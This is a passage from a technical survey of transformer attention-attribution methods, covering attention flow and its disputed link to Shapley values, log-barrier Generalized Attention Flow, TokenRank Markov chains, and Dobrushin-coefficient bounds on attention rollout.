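That paper's other reason was that a maximum flow measures "how much could be routed rather than how much arrives". If two consecutive edges each have weight 0.5 and pass on half of what they receive, a quarter arrives, but the maximum flow is a half. Under rollout's assumptions, attention flow is therefore an upper bound on a share that rollout computes exactly and with far less computation. A low flow would still be informative, since it guarantees a low rollout share.

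So the case for attention flow has to be mostly empirical, as Abnar and Zuidema's was. They argued that, with so many simplifying assumptions, rollout's strictness doesn't make it more accurate, and that attention flow, though looser, agreed somewhat better with their perturbation tests.

### Are attention flows Shapley values?

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) seemed to give attention flow a theoretical justification by connecting it with cooperative game theory. A cooperative game has a set of n players and a payoff function v that assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S of players, with v(∅) = 0. In an explanation of a model, the players might be input tokens and v(S) the model's confidence when given only the tokens in S.

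The Shapley value divides the payoff of the full group among its members. Let the players join one at a time in some order, and record how much the payoff rises when player i joins. The Shapley value is the average of this rise over all n! orders:

φ_i = (1/n!) Σ_orders [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

where P is the set of players who come before i in the order. These values add up to the payoff of the full group (efficiency). Two players who always add the same amount get the same value (symmetry), and a player who never adds anything gets zero (null player). If we add two games together, each player's values add too (additivity). No other rule has all four properties, which is a large part of why people who explain machine learning models like Shapley values.

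Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take the tokens or vectors of one layer as players. A coalition's payoff is the value of the flow when all other players are blocked. They claim that each player's Shapley value is then its outflow, the amount of flow that passes through it. According to their proof, players in the same layer have no edges between them, so blocking one doesn't affect the flow through the others. They add that this works because the flow "is only calculated once", for the whole graph.

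Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, objected that nodes in the same layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. In their example, a node can receive at most 0.5 and can pass up to 0.5 to each of two inputs, so the maximum total flow is 0.5. If we block one input, the other can take the full 0.5, so the flow through one depends on the other.

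The outcome depends on what "the value of the flow" means for a smaller coalition. Suppose we recompute the maximum flow for each coalition in this example. Then v({1}) = v({2}) = v({1, 2}) = 0.5. Whichever input joins first adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. But a maximum flow can send 0.5 through input 1 and nothing through input 2. These unequal outflows break symmetry because the two inputs are interchangeable in this game.

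Now suppose that we compute the flow once and hold it fixed, as the proof requires. Write a_i for the outflow of player i. The payoff of a coalition is then just the sum of its members' outflows:

v(S) = Σ_{i∈S} a_i

Whenever player i joins, the payoff rises by a_i, so the average rise is a_i. The theorem is true, but the same argument works for any list of numbers. If a_i is the rollout share of token i, or the number of letters in it, then a_i is still the Shapley value of the game with payoff Σ a_i. Because the result holds equally for letter counts, it isn't a reason to trust attention flows. Metzger and colleagues defined their own payoff as a sum of separately computed maximum flows and called the resulting correspondence "trivial".

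Ethayarajh and Jurafsky noted that the payoff here is the total flow, which they took to reflect the model's confidence and not whether its prediction is correct. Even the link to confidence is doubtful, because if the flow starts from one position and the factors are row-stochastic, the total is always one, however confident the model is. They also suggested using the null-player property to infer that if a token has zero flow in layer k but not in layer k − 1, the model must have extracted all the token's information about the label before layer k. This doesn't follow, since a null player in the flow game can still be relevant to the label. In the 0.5 example, a solver could give zero to either input just because it filled the other one first.

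### Non-uniqueness and Generalized Attention Flow

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, made this non-uniqueness their main objection. In the 0.5 example, sending x through one input and 0.5 − x through the other gives a maximum flow for every x from 0 to 0.5. Any weighted average of two maximum flows is also a maximum flow, so if there are two, there are infinitely many. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also showed that this affects real scores by building the same network twice, with the edges pointing up through the layers in one version and down in the other. Both versions had the same maximum total flow, but the solver returned different individual flows for the two versions on every sentence they tried.

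They concluded that the 2021 scores "cannot be considered Shapley values" because Shapley values are unique. I would make a narrower claim, since Shapley values are unique for a given game, and here each maximum flow defines a different game.

 The 2021 definition fails earlier than that, because it doesn't specify which flow supplies the payoff.

The objection does not apply to the original scores, because Abnar and Zuidema compute a separate maximum flow for each input token and use its value as the token's score. That value is unique even when many flows reach it. The objection applies only if we compute one joint flow and read off how much of it reaches each token.

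Generalized Attention Flow computes a joint flow of this kind. It adds a source connected to all the final positions and a sink connected to all the input tokens. The capacities can be any of three quantities, each averaged over heads: the attention weights, the positive part of their gradients, or the positive part of weight times gradient. The third option did best in most of Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's perturbation tests.

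Using gradients also changes which final positions can send flow. In a classifier that reads only one final vector, the last-layer attention weights of every other position have no effect on the output, so their gradients are zero. Those positions therefore send no flow under the two gradient options, but they can under the plain attention option.

These capacity formulas include no residual term, and omitting it can change the ranking. In the running example, with A1 and A2 as capacities, the separate maximum flows from position 3 to tokens 1, 2 and 3 are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Token 1 therefore ranks first, whereas token 3 ranked first when residual connections were included.

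To get a single answer, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a log barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the flow on any edge approaches zero or its capacity. With lower limits of zero, the problem becomes

maximise (total flow) + μ Σ_e [log f_e + log(c_e − f_e)]

where e runs over the edges and μ is a small positive number. The logarithms make the objective strictly concave, which means that halfway between two different solutions there would always be a better one. So there can be only one. As μ approaches zero, the total approaches the true maximum. In the 0.5 example, the two inputs are interchangeable, so the unique solution must treat them alike, and each gets 0.25 in the limit. With the barrier, the upward and downward versions of the network also gave identical scores.

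This makes the solution unique, but the barrier selects a maximum flow by its distance from the edges' limits, a criterion that corresponds to nothing in the transformer. In the running example, every maximum joint flow from position 3 gives 0.4 to token 1 and divides 0.6 between tokens 2 and 3. If the barrier covers only the attention edges that position 3 can use, token 2 gets about 0.231 in the limit. If it also covers the edges from the inputs to the extra sink, which exist only for bookkeeping and have a capacity of 3 each, token 2 gets slightly more, about 0.247.

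The scores for position 3 under each definition are:

| Definition | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| Separate maximum flows | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Any maximum joint flow | 0.40 | 0 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Joint flow with log barrier (attention edges only) | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| Shapley values with the flow recomputed for each coalition | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.0 |

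The last row comes from a game in which tokens 2 and 3 interact. Token 1 has its own route, so it always adds 0.4. Tokens 2 and 3 share an edge of capacity 0.6. If token 2 joins before token 3, it adds 0.4 and token 3 adds 0.2. In the opposite order, token 3 adds 0.6 and token 2 adds nothing. The averages are 0.2 for token 2 and 0.4 for token 3. These are Shapley values of a flow game, and they differ from the log-barrier scores. Computing them directly requires solving a maximum-flow problem for each of the 2^n coalitions.

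Azarkhalili and Libbrecht nevertheless present their scores as Shapley values. Their proof repeats the 2021 step of computing the flow once and then holding it fixed, so it again describes an additive game. The barrier makes the scores reproducible, but the Shapley theorem adds no support for them.

### Do attention weights fit no game?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also claimed that attention weights are not the Shapley values of any game if some player receives more attention than another. The additive game contradicts this too. In layer 1 of the running example, the three tokens receive total attention of 1.8, 1.0 and 0.2. If a coalition's payoff is the sum of its members' totals, then these totals are the game's Shapley values. The same construction works for rollout, which they also said could not be a Shapley value.

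Their proof misapplies efficiency, which requires the payoff of the full group to equal the total attention but does not constrain the payoffs of smaller coalitions. The proof assumes that those payoffs are also sums of attention weights, and that when a token is absent, the others redistribute their attention among the tokens that remain. Under those assumptions, every token that attends to others adds exactly one unit, because its weights sum to one, so unequal attention leads to a contradiction. The proof therefore establishes only a narrower result about games with this kind of redistribution.

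The paper's third proposition has a similar problem. According to it, leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the payoff falls when we remove one player from the full group, can't be Shapley values outside a degenerate case. But in an additive game, removing player i always reduces the payoff by a_i, so the two are equal. In the proof, the Shapley value is 1/n of the leave-one-out score plus a remainder, and a non-zero remainder is taken to mean that the two differ. In an additive game, the remainder is the other (n − 1)/n of the score.

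Ethayarajh and Jurafsky correctly point out that leave-one-out scores and Shapley values differ when players can replace each other. In the 0.5 example with recomputed flows, removing either input leaves the total flow unchanged, so both leave-one-out scores are zero, while both Shapley values are 0.25.

### Decoders and encoder-decoder models

Abnar and Zuidema defined attention flow for encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. Metzger and colleagues extended it to decoder-only models such as GPT-2. These models predict token n from the final vector at position n − 1, so the flow has that vector at one end. The causal mask removes all edges from later tokens to earlier positions.

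The mask gives early tokens more routes to the prediction. Jin, Dong and Li (2026) calculated this effect in *RIFT* for a decoder with at least two layers in which every permitted edge has the same capacity c. The maximum flow between input position s and final position t is c(t − s + 1). The flow can take a separate route through each position from s to t, and the edges from s to those positions form a cut with this capacity, so no larger flow is possible. A token 100 positions before t therefore scores 101 times as much as the token at t, although all the weights are equal.

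Metzger and colleagues wanted to correct for this by dividing each flow by a number that would make all the scores equal c in such a network. The right divisor for token m is n − m, according to Jin and colleagues' formula. Metzger and colleagues instead give 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m, where O is the number of tokens. The two m's cancel, leaving 1 + O − n, which is the same for every input token and so can't correct a bias between them.

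A cut still gives a useful bound when attention weights are unequal, as they are in real models. All flow between input s and final position t must use the last-layer edges that link t to positions s through t, so it cannot exceed the sum of their capacities. For an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, Jin and colleagues found that the flow equalled this bound exactly. In that model, attention flow is therefore a running total of last-layer capacities, and the other 27 layers don't affect it. This total can only stay the same or grow as s moves towards the start of the text, so the scores mostly follow token position.

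An encoder-decoder model, such as a translation system, reads the source text with an encoder and writes the output with a decoder. Each decoder layer has self-attention over the output so far and cross-attention to the encoder's final vectors. Metzger and colleagues join the two networks by linking the encoder's final nodes to every decoder layer, with the cross-attention weights as capacities. Each of the two sets of weights sums to one at every decoder position, so a decoder position can take in up to two units of flow per layer, compared with one for an encoder position. This fits their warning that flow values from different architectures are not comparable.

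Their examples include a sentiment classifier that labelled "John is a good killer." negative, with a probability of 0.89. Adding a smiling emoji flipped the label to positive, with a probability of 0.59, but attention flow still ranked "killer" highest among the ordinary words and gave the emoji little flow. Some individual heads had a flow of 1.0 to the emoji, but averaging over heads diluted it.

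### Computing cost

Abnar and Zuidema estimate that attention flow takes on the order of d² × n⁴ operations for d layers and n tokens, which is the square of the number of edges. With 12 layers and 100 tokens, that is 14.4 billion operations, compared with 120,000 by their estimate for rollout. The running time of newer algorithms grows only slightly faster than the number of edges, but a 12-layer encoder with 1,000 tokens has 12 million edges. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht needed 2.3 seconds for a ten-word sentence, compared with 0.15 seconds for rollout. To save time, Metzger and colleagues suggest skipping or averaging layers and merging neighbouring tokens, and *FlowPrune* prunes the flow network before computing the flow.

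The separate-flow version is slower still, because it solves a new problem for each token. On short passages from Wikipedia, Jin and colleagues' solver took about 73 seconds to score every token in a prompt, while rollout took 0.1 milliseconds. They also directly measured the effect that attention flow is meant to predict, by replacing each token and running the model again. This was faster than attention flow, taking 4.4 seconds per prompt for the Qwen3 model and 11.4 seconds for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, both on a GPU.

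## One attention matrix as a repeated Markov chain

Attention rollout and attention flow use each layer's attention matrix once. Erel and colleagues instead take a single matrix, from one head or averaged over several, and use it for every step of a Markov chain. They interpret the matrix's higher powers as indirect attention, which goes from one token to another through other tokens. They use the chain's stationary distribution as a measure of each token's overall importance and call it TokenRank, after PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages.

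### Repeated steps

A walker starts at some token and moves to another at random, with the current token's attention weights as probabilities. If the row vector v_n lists the probabilities of finding the walker at each token after n steps, then

v_(n+1) = v_n A

Repeating this until the vector stops changing is the power method, a standard way to compute a stationary distribution. With the layer 2 matrix A2 of the running example, a walker that starts at position 3 has the distribution [0.8, 0, 0.2] after one step, [0.96, 0, 0.04] after two steps and [0.992, 0, 0.008] after three.

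Two common ways of displaying attention correspond to the first step of such a chain. A single row of A is the distribution after one step from one token. The column sums of A are, up to a constant factor, the distribution after one step from a uniform start, which for A2 is [0.733, 0.200, 0.067]. A column sum counts attention from every token equally, whereas further steps give more weight to attention from tokens that themselves receive a lot of it. To find which tokens attend to a given token, Erel and colleagues rescale the columns so that each sums to one, and the walker then moves along columns instead of rows.

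Others had already applied PageRank to attention. *Match-Ignition* (2021) used it to drop unimportant words between layers when processing long texts, and *Zero-TPrune* (2023) used a weighted version to choose which tokens a trained transformer could discard.

### When the walk settles down

If a chain is irreducible and aperiodic, it has exactly one stationary distribution and converges to it from every starting point. Irreducible means the walker can get from any token to any other. Aperiodic means returns to a token are not restricted to multiples of some fixed number of steps greater than one. A chain of two tokens that each give all their weight to the other is irreducible but not aperiodic, because the walker alternates between them.

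Without a mask, softmax attention meets both conditions, since every weight is positive unless the computer rounds it to zero. A causal mask breaks the first condition because the walker can only stay or move to an earlier token, and it can never leave token 1. Every row gives token 1 some weight, so the walker eventually gets there, and the stationary distribution of A2 is [1, 0, 0]. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) notes that the mask alone determines this vector, so a trained head and a random one have the same TokenRank. Walking along the columns doesn't help, because with softmax weights the walker then ends up at the last token.

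PageRank's remedy is teleportation. At each step the walker follows the attention weights with probability β, and with probability 1 − β jumps to a token chosen uniformly from all n. The new transition matrix is

G = βA + (1 − β)(1/n)J

where J is a matrix of ones. Every entry of G is positive, so G has one stationary distribution π. With β = 0.85 and three tokens, jumps bring 0.05 to each token per step. In A2, tokens 2 and 3 receive attention only from themselves, so

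π_2 = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.6 π_2 = 0.102

π_3 = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.2 π_3 = 0.060

Token 1 has the remaining 0.838.

For a causal matrix, these scores depend heavily on β. With β = 0.5 they are about [0.577, 0.238, 0.185], and with β = 0.99 they are [0.988, 0.008, 0.004]. *Advanced Linear Algebra with Applications* (2026) describes Google's 0.85 as a compromise between fidelity to the links and limiting computation. This gives no reason to prefer 0.85 for attention.

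The scores also depend on where the jumps land. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Kim and Park, 2026) uses a version of PageRank to decide which tokens' keys and values a language model can delete from memory while generating text. It makes jumps to recent tokens twice as likely as jumps to older ones. If token 3 counts as recent in the example, the scores become about [0.833, 0.077, 0.090], and token 3 overtakes token 2 even though the attention weights are the same.

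Writing u for the distribution of the jumps, we can expand π as a series:

π = (1 − β)(u + βuA + β²uA² + β³uA³ + …)

TokenRank with teleportation is thus a weighted average over walks of every length, with less weight on longer walks. The average length is β/(1 − β), or about 5.7 steps when β = 0.85.

### The second eigenvalue and metastable groups

How fast the chain settles depends on its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of A is a number λ for which some non-zero row vector x satisfies xA = λx. The stationary distribution has eigenvalue 1, and no eigenvalue of a row-stochastic matrix is larger in absolute value. In the long run, each step multiplies the remaining distance from the stationary distribution by roughly |λ2|, where λ2 is the next largest eigenvalue. For A2, |λ2| is 0.6, and a walker that starts at position 2 is still there with probability 0.6 after one step, 0.36 after two and 0.216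 after three. *Notes on the Second Eigenvalue of the Google Matrix* relates |λ2| to the Dobrushin coefficient of high powers of the matrix, which measures the distance between their rows.

Teleportation makes the chain settle faster. Suppose xG = λx and λ is not 1. The rows of G sum to one, so x and λx have the same total, which means the entries of x sum to zero. The teleportation term is then zero, so βxA = λx. Therefore λ is β times an eigenvalue of A, and its size is at most β. The eigenvalues of A2 are 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and teleportation with β = 0.85 changes them to 1, 0.51 and 0.17. Eldén (2003), in *A Note on the Eigenvalues of the Google Matrix*, points out that the power method was the only practical choice for a matrix with 3 or 4 billion rows, so this guaranteed rate mattered to Google.

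Slow convergence can reveal groups of tokens. In an unmasked example with four image patches, two from a cat and two from the grass, each patch gives 0.475 of its attention to itself, 0.475 to its partner and 0.025 to each patch of the other pair. The walker stays in its pair with probability 0.95 at each step, so it leaves once in 20 steps on average, and λ2 is 0.9. Groups in which a chain remains for a long time are called metastable. After ten steps, the walker is in its original pair with probability 0.67. TokenRank, the stationary distribution, gives each patch 0.25, so it doesn't show the groups that are visible in the early steps.

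Erel and colleagues' main observation is that patches from semantically similar regions form metastable groups. In one head of DINOv1, an image model trained without labels, λ2 was 0.44 for a photograph and 0.16 for random pixels. They suggest that heads with a large λ2 carry more useful information, so they weight each head's matrix by its λ2 when averaging.

A large λ2 can have other causes. Two tokens that give 0.95 of their weight to each other and 0.05 to themselves have a second eigenvalue of −0.9, and the chain settles slowly because the walker keeps switching between them. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that layers with a large λ2 often coincide with the appearance of outlier tokens, whose vectors are unusually long and which tend to lie in uninformative parts of the image. λ2 also doesn't show how many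 groups there are. Three nearly separate groups produce two eigenvalues near one in addition to the first, and λ2 is only the larger of the two. Finding the groups from eigenvectors is difficult because small changes in the attention can rotate the eigenvectors a long way, according to *SPARK* (2026), a segmentation method based on random walks.

Under a causal mask, λ2 is simply the largest weight that any token after the first gives to itself, because the attention matrix is triangular and the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) uses this fact in its analysis of causal attention. A single later token that attends almost entirely to itself can bring λ2 close to one, whatever the other tokens do. If all the scores are equal, the head has no preferences, but token i still gives itself a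 weight of 1/i, so λ2 is 0.5, higher than for the photograph above. To separate what a head has learned from what the mask imposes, *Transient Reserves* shuffles each row's weights among the permitted positions and counts only the excess over the shuffled matrices. Weighting a language model's heads by λ2 would require a similar baseline.

### Segmentation with two steps

Erel and colleagues tested indirect attention on ImageNet Segmentation, a benchmark of 4,276 images from 445 categories in which a method must mark the named object's pixels. They used FLUX-Schnell, an image generator that processes words and image patches in the same attention matrix. They added noise to each image, ran two denoising steps, and averaged the matrices over both steps and the last ten layers of one type, using λ2 weights for the heads. They then took two steps along the columns, starting from the token for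 the object's name.

The comparison includes ConceptAttention, the previous best method, which uses the same generator. In the table, mIoU is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their union, averaged over the benchmark. mAP measures how well a map ranks object pixels above background pixels, without a cut-off.

| Method | Accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | 83.07 | 71.04 | 90.45 |
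| Columns, one step | 80.55 | 64.02 | 87.20 |
| Columns, two steps | 84.12 | 70.20 | 94.29 |
| Columns, three steps | 79.25 | 63.32 | 89.80 |
| Rows, one step | 73.96 | 54.65 | 82.64 |
| Rows, two steps | 83.73 | 69.58 | 93.68 |
| Rows, three steps | 82.93 | 68.81 | 94.01 |

Two steps of the chain score clearly higher than ConceptAttention on mAP and slightly higher on accuracy, but not higher on mIoU. The second step greatly improves results in either direction of the chain. A third step makes the column version worse than a single step on accuracy and mIoU. Erel and colleagues attribute this to the column version's stationary distribution, which tends to highlight the background. Removing the λ2 weights barely changes the two-step scores, which are then 84.00 for accuracy, 70.02 for mIoU and 94.28 for mAP.

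These results are good evidence that a second step makes useful object masks, but weak evidence about information flow, because smoothing would explain them equally well. Patches of one object tend to have similar vectors and attend to one another, so a second step fills in patches that the first one missed. Repeated steps over a table of colour similarities could sharpen a mask in the same way, even though such a table doesn't record what a network computed.

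An earlier paper, *Repurposing Stable Diffusion Attention for Training-Free Unsupervised Interactive Segmentation* (2024), also iterates an attention matrix from an image generator, but first rescales it so that both its rows and its columns sum to one. The uniform distribution is then stationary, so TokenRank would give every patch the same score. All the useful information is in how the walk approaches this limit, and the method builds its map from the number of iterations.

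### Does TokenRank find important tokens?

To test TokenRank itself, Erel and colleagues first trained linear classifiers on attention maps from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The only input was the maps from all layers and heads, not the image or the token vectors. Accuracy with TokenRank maps was 77.5% for DINOv1, 93.3% for its successor DINOv2 and 76.1% for CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. With column sums it was 75.5%, 91.3% and 75.8%. The class token's attention row did better than TokenRank for both DINO models, at 79.9% and 95.1%, and worse for CLIP, at 74.9%. TokenRank maps therefore contain slightly more information about the class than column sums do, but the experiment did not test whether the model relies on the tokens they highlight.

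In their masking experiment on 5,000 ImageNet images, Erel and colleagues blocked attention to more and more tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how quickly classification accuracy fell. They blocked attention only in the first half of the layers, because blocking it in more layers made accuracy collapse too fast to compare rankings. Each score is the area under the accuracy curve, relative to the original accuracy, so a lower score means the ranking was better at identifying important tokens.

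| Model | TokenRank | Column sum | Central patch's attention | Class token's attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| DINOv1 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| DINOv2 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

TokenRank has the lowest score for every model, but its lead over the next best ranking exceeds 0.01 only for DINOv2. One step already gives most of the advantage over a random order. The experiment also leaves the class token unblocked, although TokenRank placed it first in almost all heads and layers, because blocking it ruined the accuracy under any ranking. TokenRank does pick out patches that matter better than the other rankings, but mostly by a small margin. The experiment doesn't show whether those patches matter because of indirect attention.

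Self-attention guidance blurs the regions an image generator attends to most and steers the generator away from the blurred result. The original technique chooses those regions by column sums, but Erel and colleagues used TokenRank instead. Over 50,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, this raised the Inception Score, a measure of quality, from 17.69 to 18.37 and reduced the FID, a statistical distance from real images, from 52.48 to 50.14. However, the FID was 45.77 with no guidance at all, so TokenRank reversed only part of the increase caused by guidance. Erel and colleagues also report in their poster that TokenRank improves DiffSeg, an existing segmentation method, when used to choose its starting points.

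Kim and Park ranked tokens in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B in two ways, by the attention a position gives them directly and by the result of spreading the same attention over several steps. The multi-step ranking agreed better with the attention that tokens received later in the text. Deleting the tokens it ranked low also changed the model's output less than deleting those ranked low by direct attention. This is the best evidence that repeated steps add something in a causal model, but it concerns prediction. Tokens linked to much-attended tokens are likely to receive attention later, and this can be true even if no information travelled along those links.

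The full method needed several additions, including never deleting attention sinks (tokens that receive much attention whatever their content) and multiplying each PageRank score by the length of the token's value vector. On a Llama model with half the memory deleted, Kim and Park's method scored 47.5 on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, and the best competitor scored 47.1. On Gemma-3-12B with 90% deleted, a competitor called TOVA did better than both of their variants.

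### No layer performs the iteration

A transformer layer applies its attention matrix once, and the next layer computes a new one from the updated vectors. Erel and colleagues accept that "the attention mechanism only implements direct influence between tokens", but argue that indirect paths still help us understand a head. In layer 1 of the running example, position 3 attends to token 2 with weight 0.8, and position 2 attends to token 1 with weight 0.8. The third row of A1 × A1 is [0.64, 0.32, 0.04], so two steps of the chain assign 64% to token 1. But the vector at position 3 after that layer is 0.8x_2 + 1.2x_3, which contains nothing from token 1.

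This is because all positions in a layer read from the same incoming vectors, so position 3 reads position 2 as it was before position 2 took in token 1. Position 3 could pick up token 1 from position 2 only in the next layer, with that layer's weights, and in the example the layer 2 weight on position 2 is zero. Rollout handles this correctly because it multiplies A2 by A1. Running the Markov chain for more steps makes the error worse, and in the limit all of position 3's weight goes to token 1.

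The segmentation experiment departs further from the network's computation because it averages ten layers' attention matrices before taking two steps. If we ignore the column rescaling, the square of this average is the average of 100 pairwise products. Ten of these multiply a layer's matrix by itself, and 45 combine two different layers in the opposite order from the network.

Erel and colleagues also use the chain to interpret rollout's residual term. If vA = v, then

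v(I + A)/2 = (v + v)/2 = v

so adding the identity leaves the stationary distribution of a single chain unchanged and only slows convergence. For A2, λ2 rises from 0.6 to 0.8. This does not carry over to a product of different layers. In the running example, the third row of A2 A1 is [0.80, 0.16, 0.04] and the corresponding rollout row is [0.40, 0.24, 0.36], so the residual term changes which token comes second.

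Averaging each matrix with the identity can change even the stationary distribution of a product. Take two tokens without a mask, with B1 = [0.9, 0.1; 0.5, 0.5] in layer 1 and B2 = [0.5, 0.5; 0.1, 0.9] in layer 2. The stationary distribution of B2 B1 is about [0.643, 0.357], but after averaging it is about [0.559, 0.441]. The argument for a single chain fails because B1 and B2 have different stationary distributions, so no distribution v satisfies both v B1 = v and v B2 = v.

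Powers of one matrix would describe a real computation if successive layers had identical attention matrices, together with rollout's other assumptions. A layer can also be designed to carry out the walk. *LiSA* (2026), an architecture for image models, replaces the attention matrix with

(1 − β)(I − βS)^(−1)

where S is a row-stochastic matrix computed from queries and keys. Row i lists where a walker from token i ends up if it stops with probability 1 − β before each step. This is the same series as PageRank's, with every jump returning to token i. In such a layer the indirect weights are the actual coefficients of the value vectors, whereas in a standard transformer they exist only in the analyst's calculation.

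## Convergence theorems for products of attention matrices

If a random walk applies the same attention matrix at every step and converges to a single stationary distribution, the rows of the matrix's powers all approach that distribution. Bengio and Frasconi, in *Diffusion of Context and Credit Information in Markovian Models*, use this classical theorem to explain why such a chain gradually loses information about its starting state. The theorem does not cover rollout, which multiplies a different matrix at each layer.

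The two-token layers from the previous section, B1 = [0.9, 0.1; 0.5, 0.5] and B2 = [0.5, 0.5; 0.1, 0.9], have the stationary distributions [5/6, 1/6] and [1/6, 5/6]. Suppose a deep model alternates them, with B1 at the bottom. The product of the first two layers has the rows [0.70, 0.30] and [0.54, 0.46]. After four layers the rows are about [0.652, 0.348] and [0.626, 0.374]. As more layers are added, both rows approach about [0.643, 0.357], which is not the stationary distribution of either layer.

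A sequence of matrices is weakly ergodic if the rows of its products become arbitrarily close to one another as the number of factors grows, whichever layer the product starts from. This can happen even if the layers share no stationary distribution.

### What replaces the stationary distribution

Parasnis, Franceschetti and Touri (2022), in *Towards a Perron-Frobenius Theorem for Strongly Aperiodic Stochastic Chains*, study a direct substitute for the stationary distribution. It is a sequence of probability vectors, one per layer, such that each layer's matrix turns its vector into the next one down:

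π_ℓ F_ℓ = π_(ℓ−1)

For rollout, these vectors are the walker's distribution at each layer on the way down. They don't give a single ranking of tokens, because in a model with finitely many layers any distribution at the top starts a valid sequence. For infinitely many layers, Parasnis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the sequence is unique and its entries stay above a fixed positive number. One condition is that the diagonal entries of the matrices have a positive lower bound, which rollout factors meet because theirs are at least one half. Another is that, over the layers, the weight any group of tokens gives to the rest is comparable to the weight it gets back. A causal mask violates this condition because token 1 attends only to itself.

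In rollout, the common row converges as we add layers, which weak ergodicity alone does not guarantee. It converges because each new layer multiplies from the left. Every row of F R is a weighted average of the rows of R, so the largest entry in a column cannot rise and the smallest cannot fall. As the gap between them closes, the column converges to a single value. The limit therefore depends mostly on the lowest layers. In the alternating example, it is [0.643, 0.357] if B1 is the bottom layer and [0.357, 0.643] if B2 is, whichever of the two is at the top.

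### The Dobrushin coefficient

To measure how far the rows of a row-stochastic matrix P are from agreeing, we can take the two most different rows and halve the L1 distance between them (the sum of the absolute differences of their entries):

κ(P) = ½ max_(i,k) Σ_j |P(i, j) − P(k, j)|

This is the Dobrushin coefficient. For any two numbers, |a − b| = a + b − 2 min(a, b), and each row sums to one, so an equivalent formula is

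κ(P) = 1 − min_(i,k) Σ_j min(P(i, j), P(k, j))

The sum in the second formula is the overlap of rows i and k. The coefficient is zero if all rows are equal and one if some pair of rows has no overlap. In the running example, the rollout rows for positions 1 and 3 are [1, 0, 0] and [0.40, 0.24, 0.36]. They overlap by 0.40, less than any other pair, so κ(R) = 0.6.

The coefficient limits how much difference between tokens can survive a multiplication by P. Let x be a list of numbers, one per token, and let osc(x) be its largest entry minus its smallest. Then

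osc(Px) ≤ κ(P) osc(x)

To prove this, we take any two rows of P and remove their overlap from both. The removed part contributes the same amount to both entries of Px, so it cancels when we subtract them. Both rows have the same amount left, which is at most κ(P). The difference is largest if one remainder falls entirely on the largest entry of x and the other on the smallest, so the two entries of Px differ by at most κ(P) osc(x).

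The same inequality shows that coefficients multiply. If x has an oscillation of at most one, then osc(PQx) ≤ κ(P) osc(Qx) ≤ κ(P) κ(Q). For some x, osc(PQx) equals κ(PQ) exactly: take the two most different rows of PQ, and set x to one where the first row is larger and to zero elsewhere. Therefore

κ(PQ) ≤ κ(P) κ(Q)

This property, called submultiplicativity, holds for any two row-stochastic matrices, so it applies to layers that differ. The modulus of the second eigenvalue, |λ2|, need not be submultiplicative when the matrices differ. For a single matrix, |λ2| is never larger than κ, as Rola notes.

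### One explanation for every output

Biccari and colleagues turn the coefficient into a statement about a rollout table. Let v be the average of the rows of R, and let D be the largest L1 distance between any row and v. For n tokens,

κ(R) ≤ D ≤ 2 (n − 1)/n × κ(R)

The proof uses the fact that a row minus v is the average of that row's differences from all n rows. One of these differences is zero, and each of the others has an L1 length of at most 2κ(R). In the running example, v is [0.64, 0.24, 0.12] and the first row is furthest from it, so D is 0.72, which lies between the limits of 0.6 and 0.8.

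If κ(R) is close to zero, every output position has almost the same explanation. For example, if a model labels each word of a sentence with its part of speech, a collapsed rollout attributes the labels of word 3 and word 9 to the input words in almost the same proportions.

The explanation is also nearly independent of the upper layers. After layer ℓ, the entries in any column differ by at most κ(R_ℓ), and every later entry in that column is a weighted average of them. If κ(R_11) = 0.001, attention in the remaining layers can change any token's share by at most 0.001.

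We can't tell what the common row looks like just from knowing that the rows agree. Biccari and colleagues point out that κ is zero both for a table with 1/n in every cell and for a table in which every row puts all its weight on token 1. A small κ is therefore no evidence that the model has found a few important tokens.

### Bounds for one layer and for the whole model

Each rollout factor is half identity, which keeps its rows apart. Rows i and k of F = (I + A)/2 differ by half the difference between two rows of the identity plus half the difference between two rows of A. The first part contributes one half to the coefficient and the second at most κ(A)/2. Biccari and colleagues thus have an upper bound for each layer, and multiplying the layers gives a bound for the whole rollout:

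κ(F) ≤ (1 + κ(A))/2

κ(R) ≤ Π_ℓ κ(F_ℓ) ≤ Π_ℓ (1 + κ(A_ℓ))/2

Softmax weights are positive, so without a mask κ(A_ℓ) is below one at every layer, but this does not guarantee that the depth bound goes to zero. Suppose there are two tokens, and in layer ℓ each attends to the other with weight 1/(ℓ + 1)² and to itself with the remaining weight. Every layer's coefficient is below one, but the coefficient of the product approaches a positive limit, so the rows of the product do not converge to each other. Bengio and Frasconi overlook this when they infer convergence from coefficients below one. Biccari and colleagues give a sufficient condition for convergence, that every κ(A_ℓ) stays below some fixed number smaller than one.

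They also prove a lower bound. For n tokens, every rollout factor satisfies

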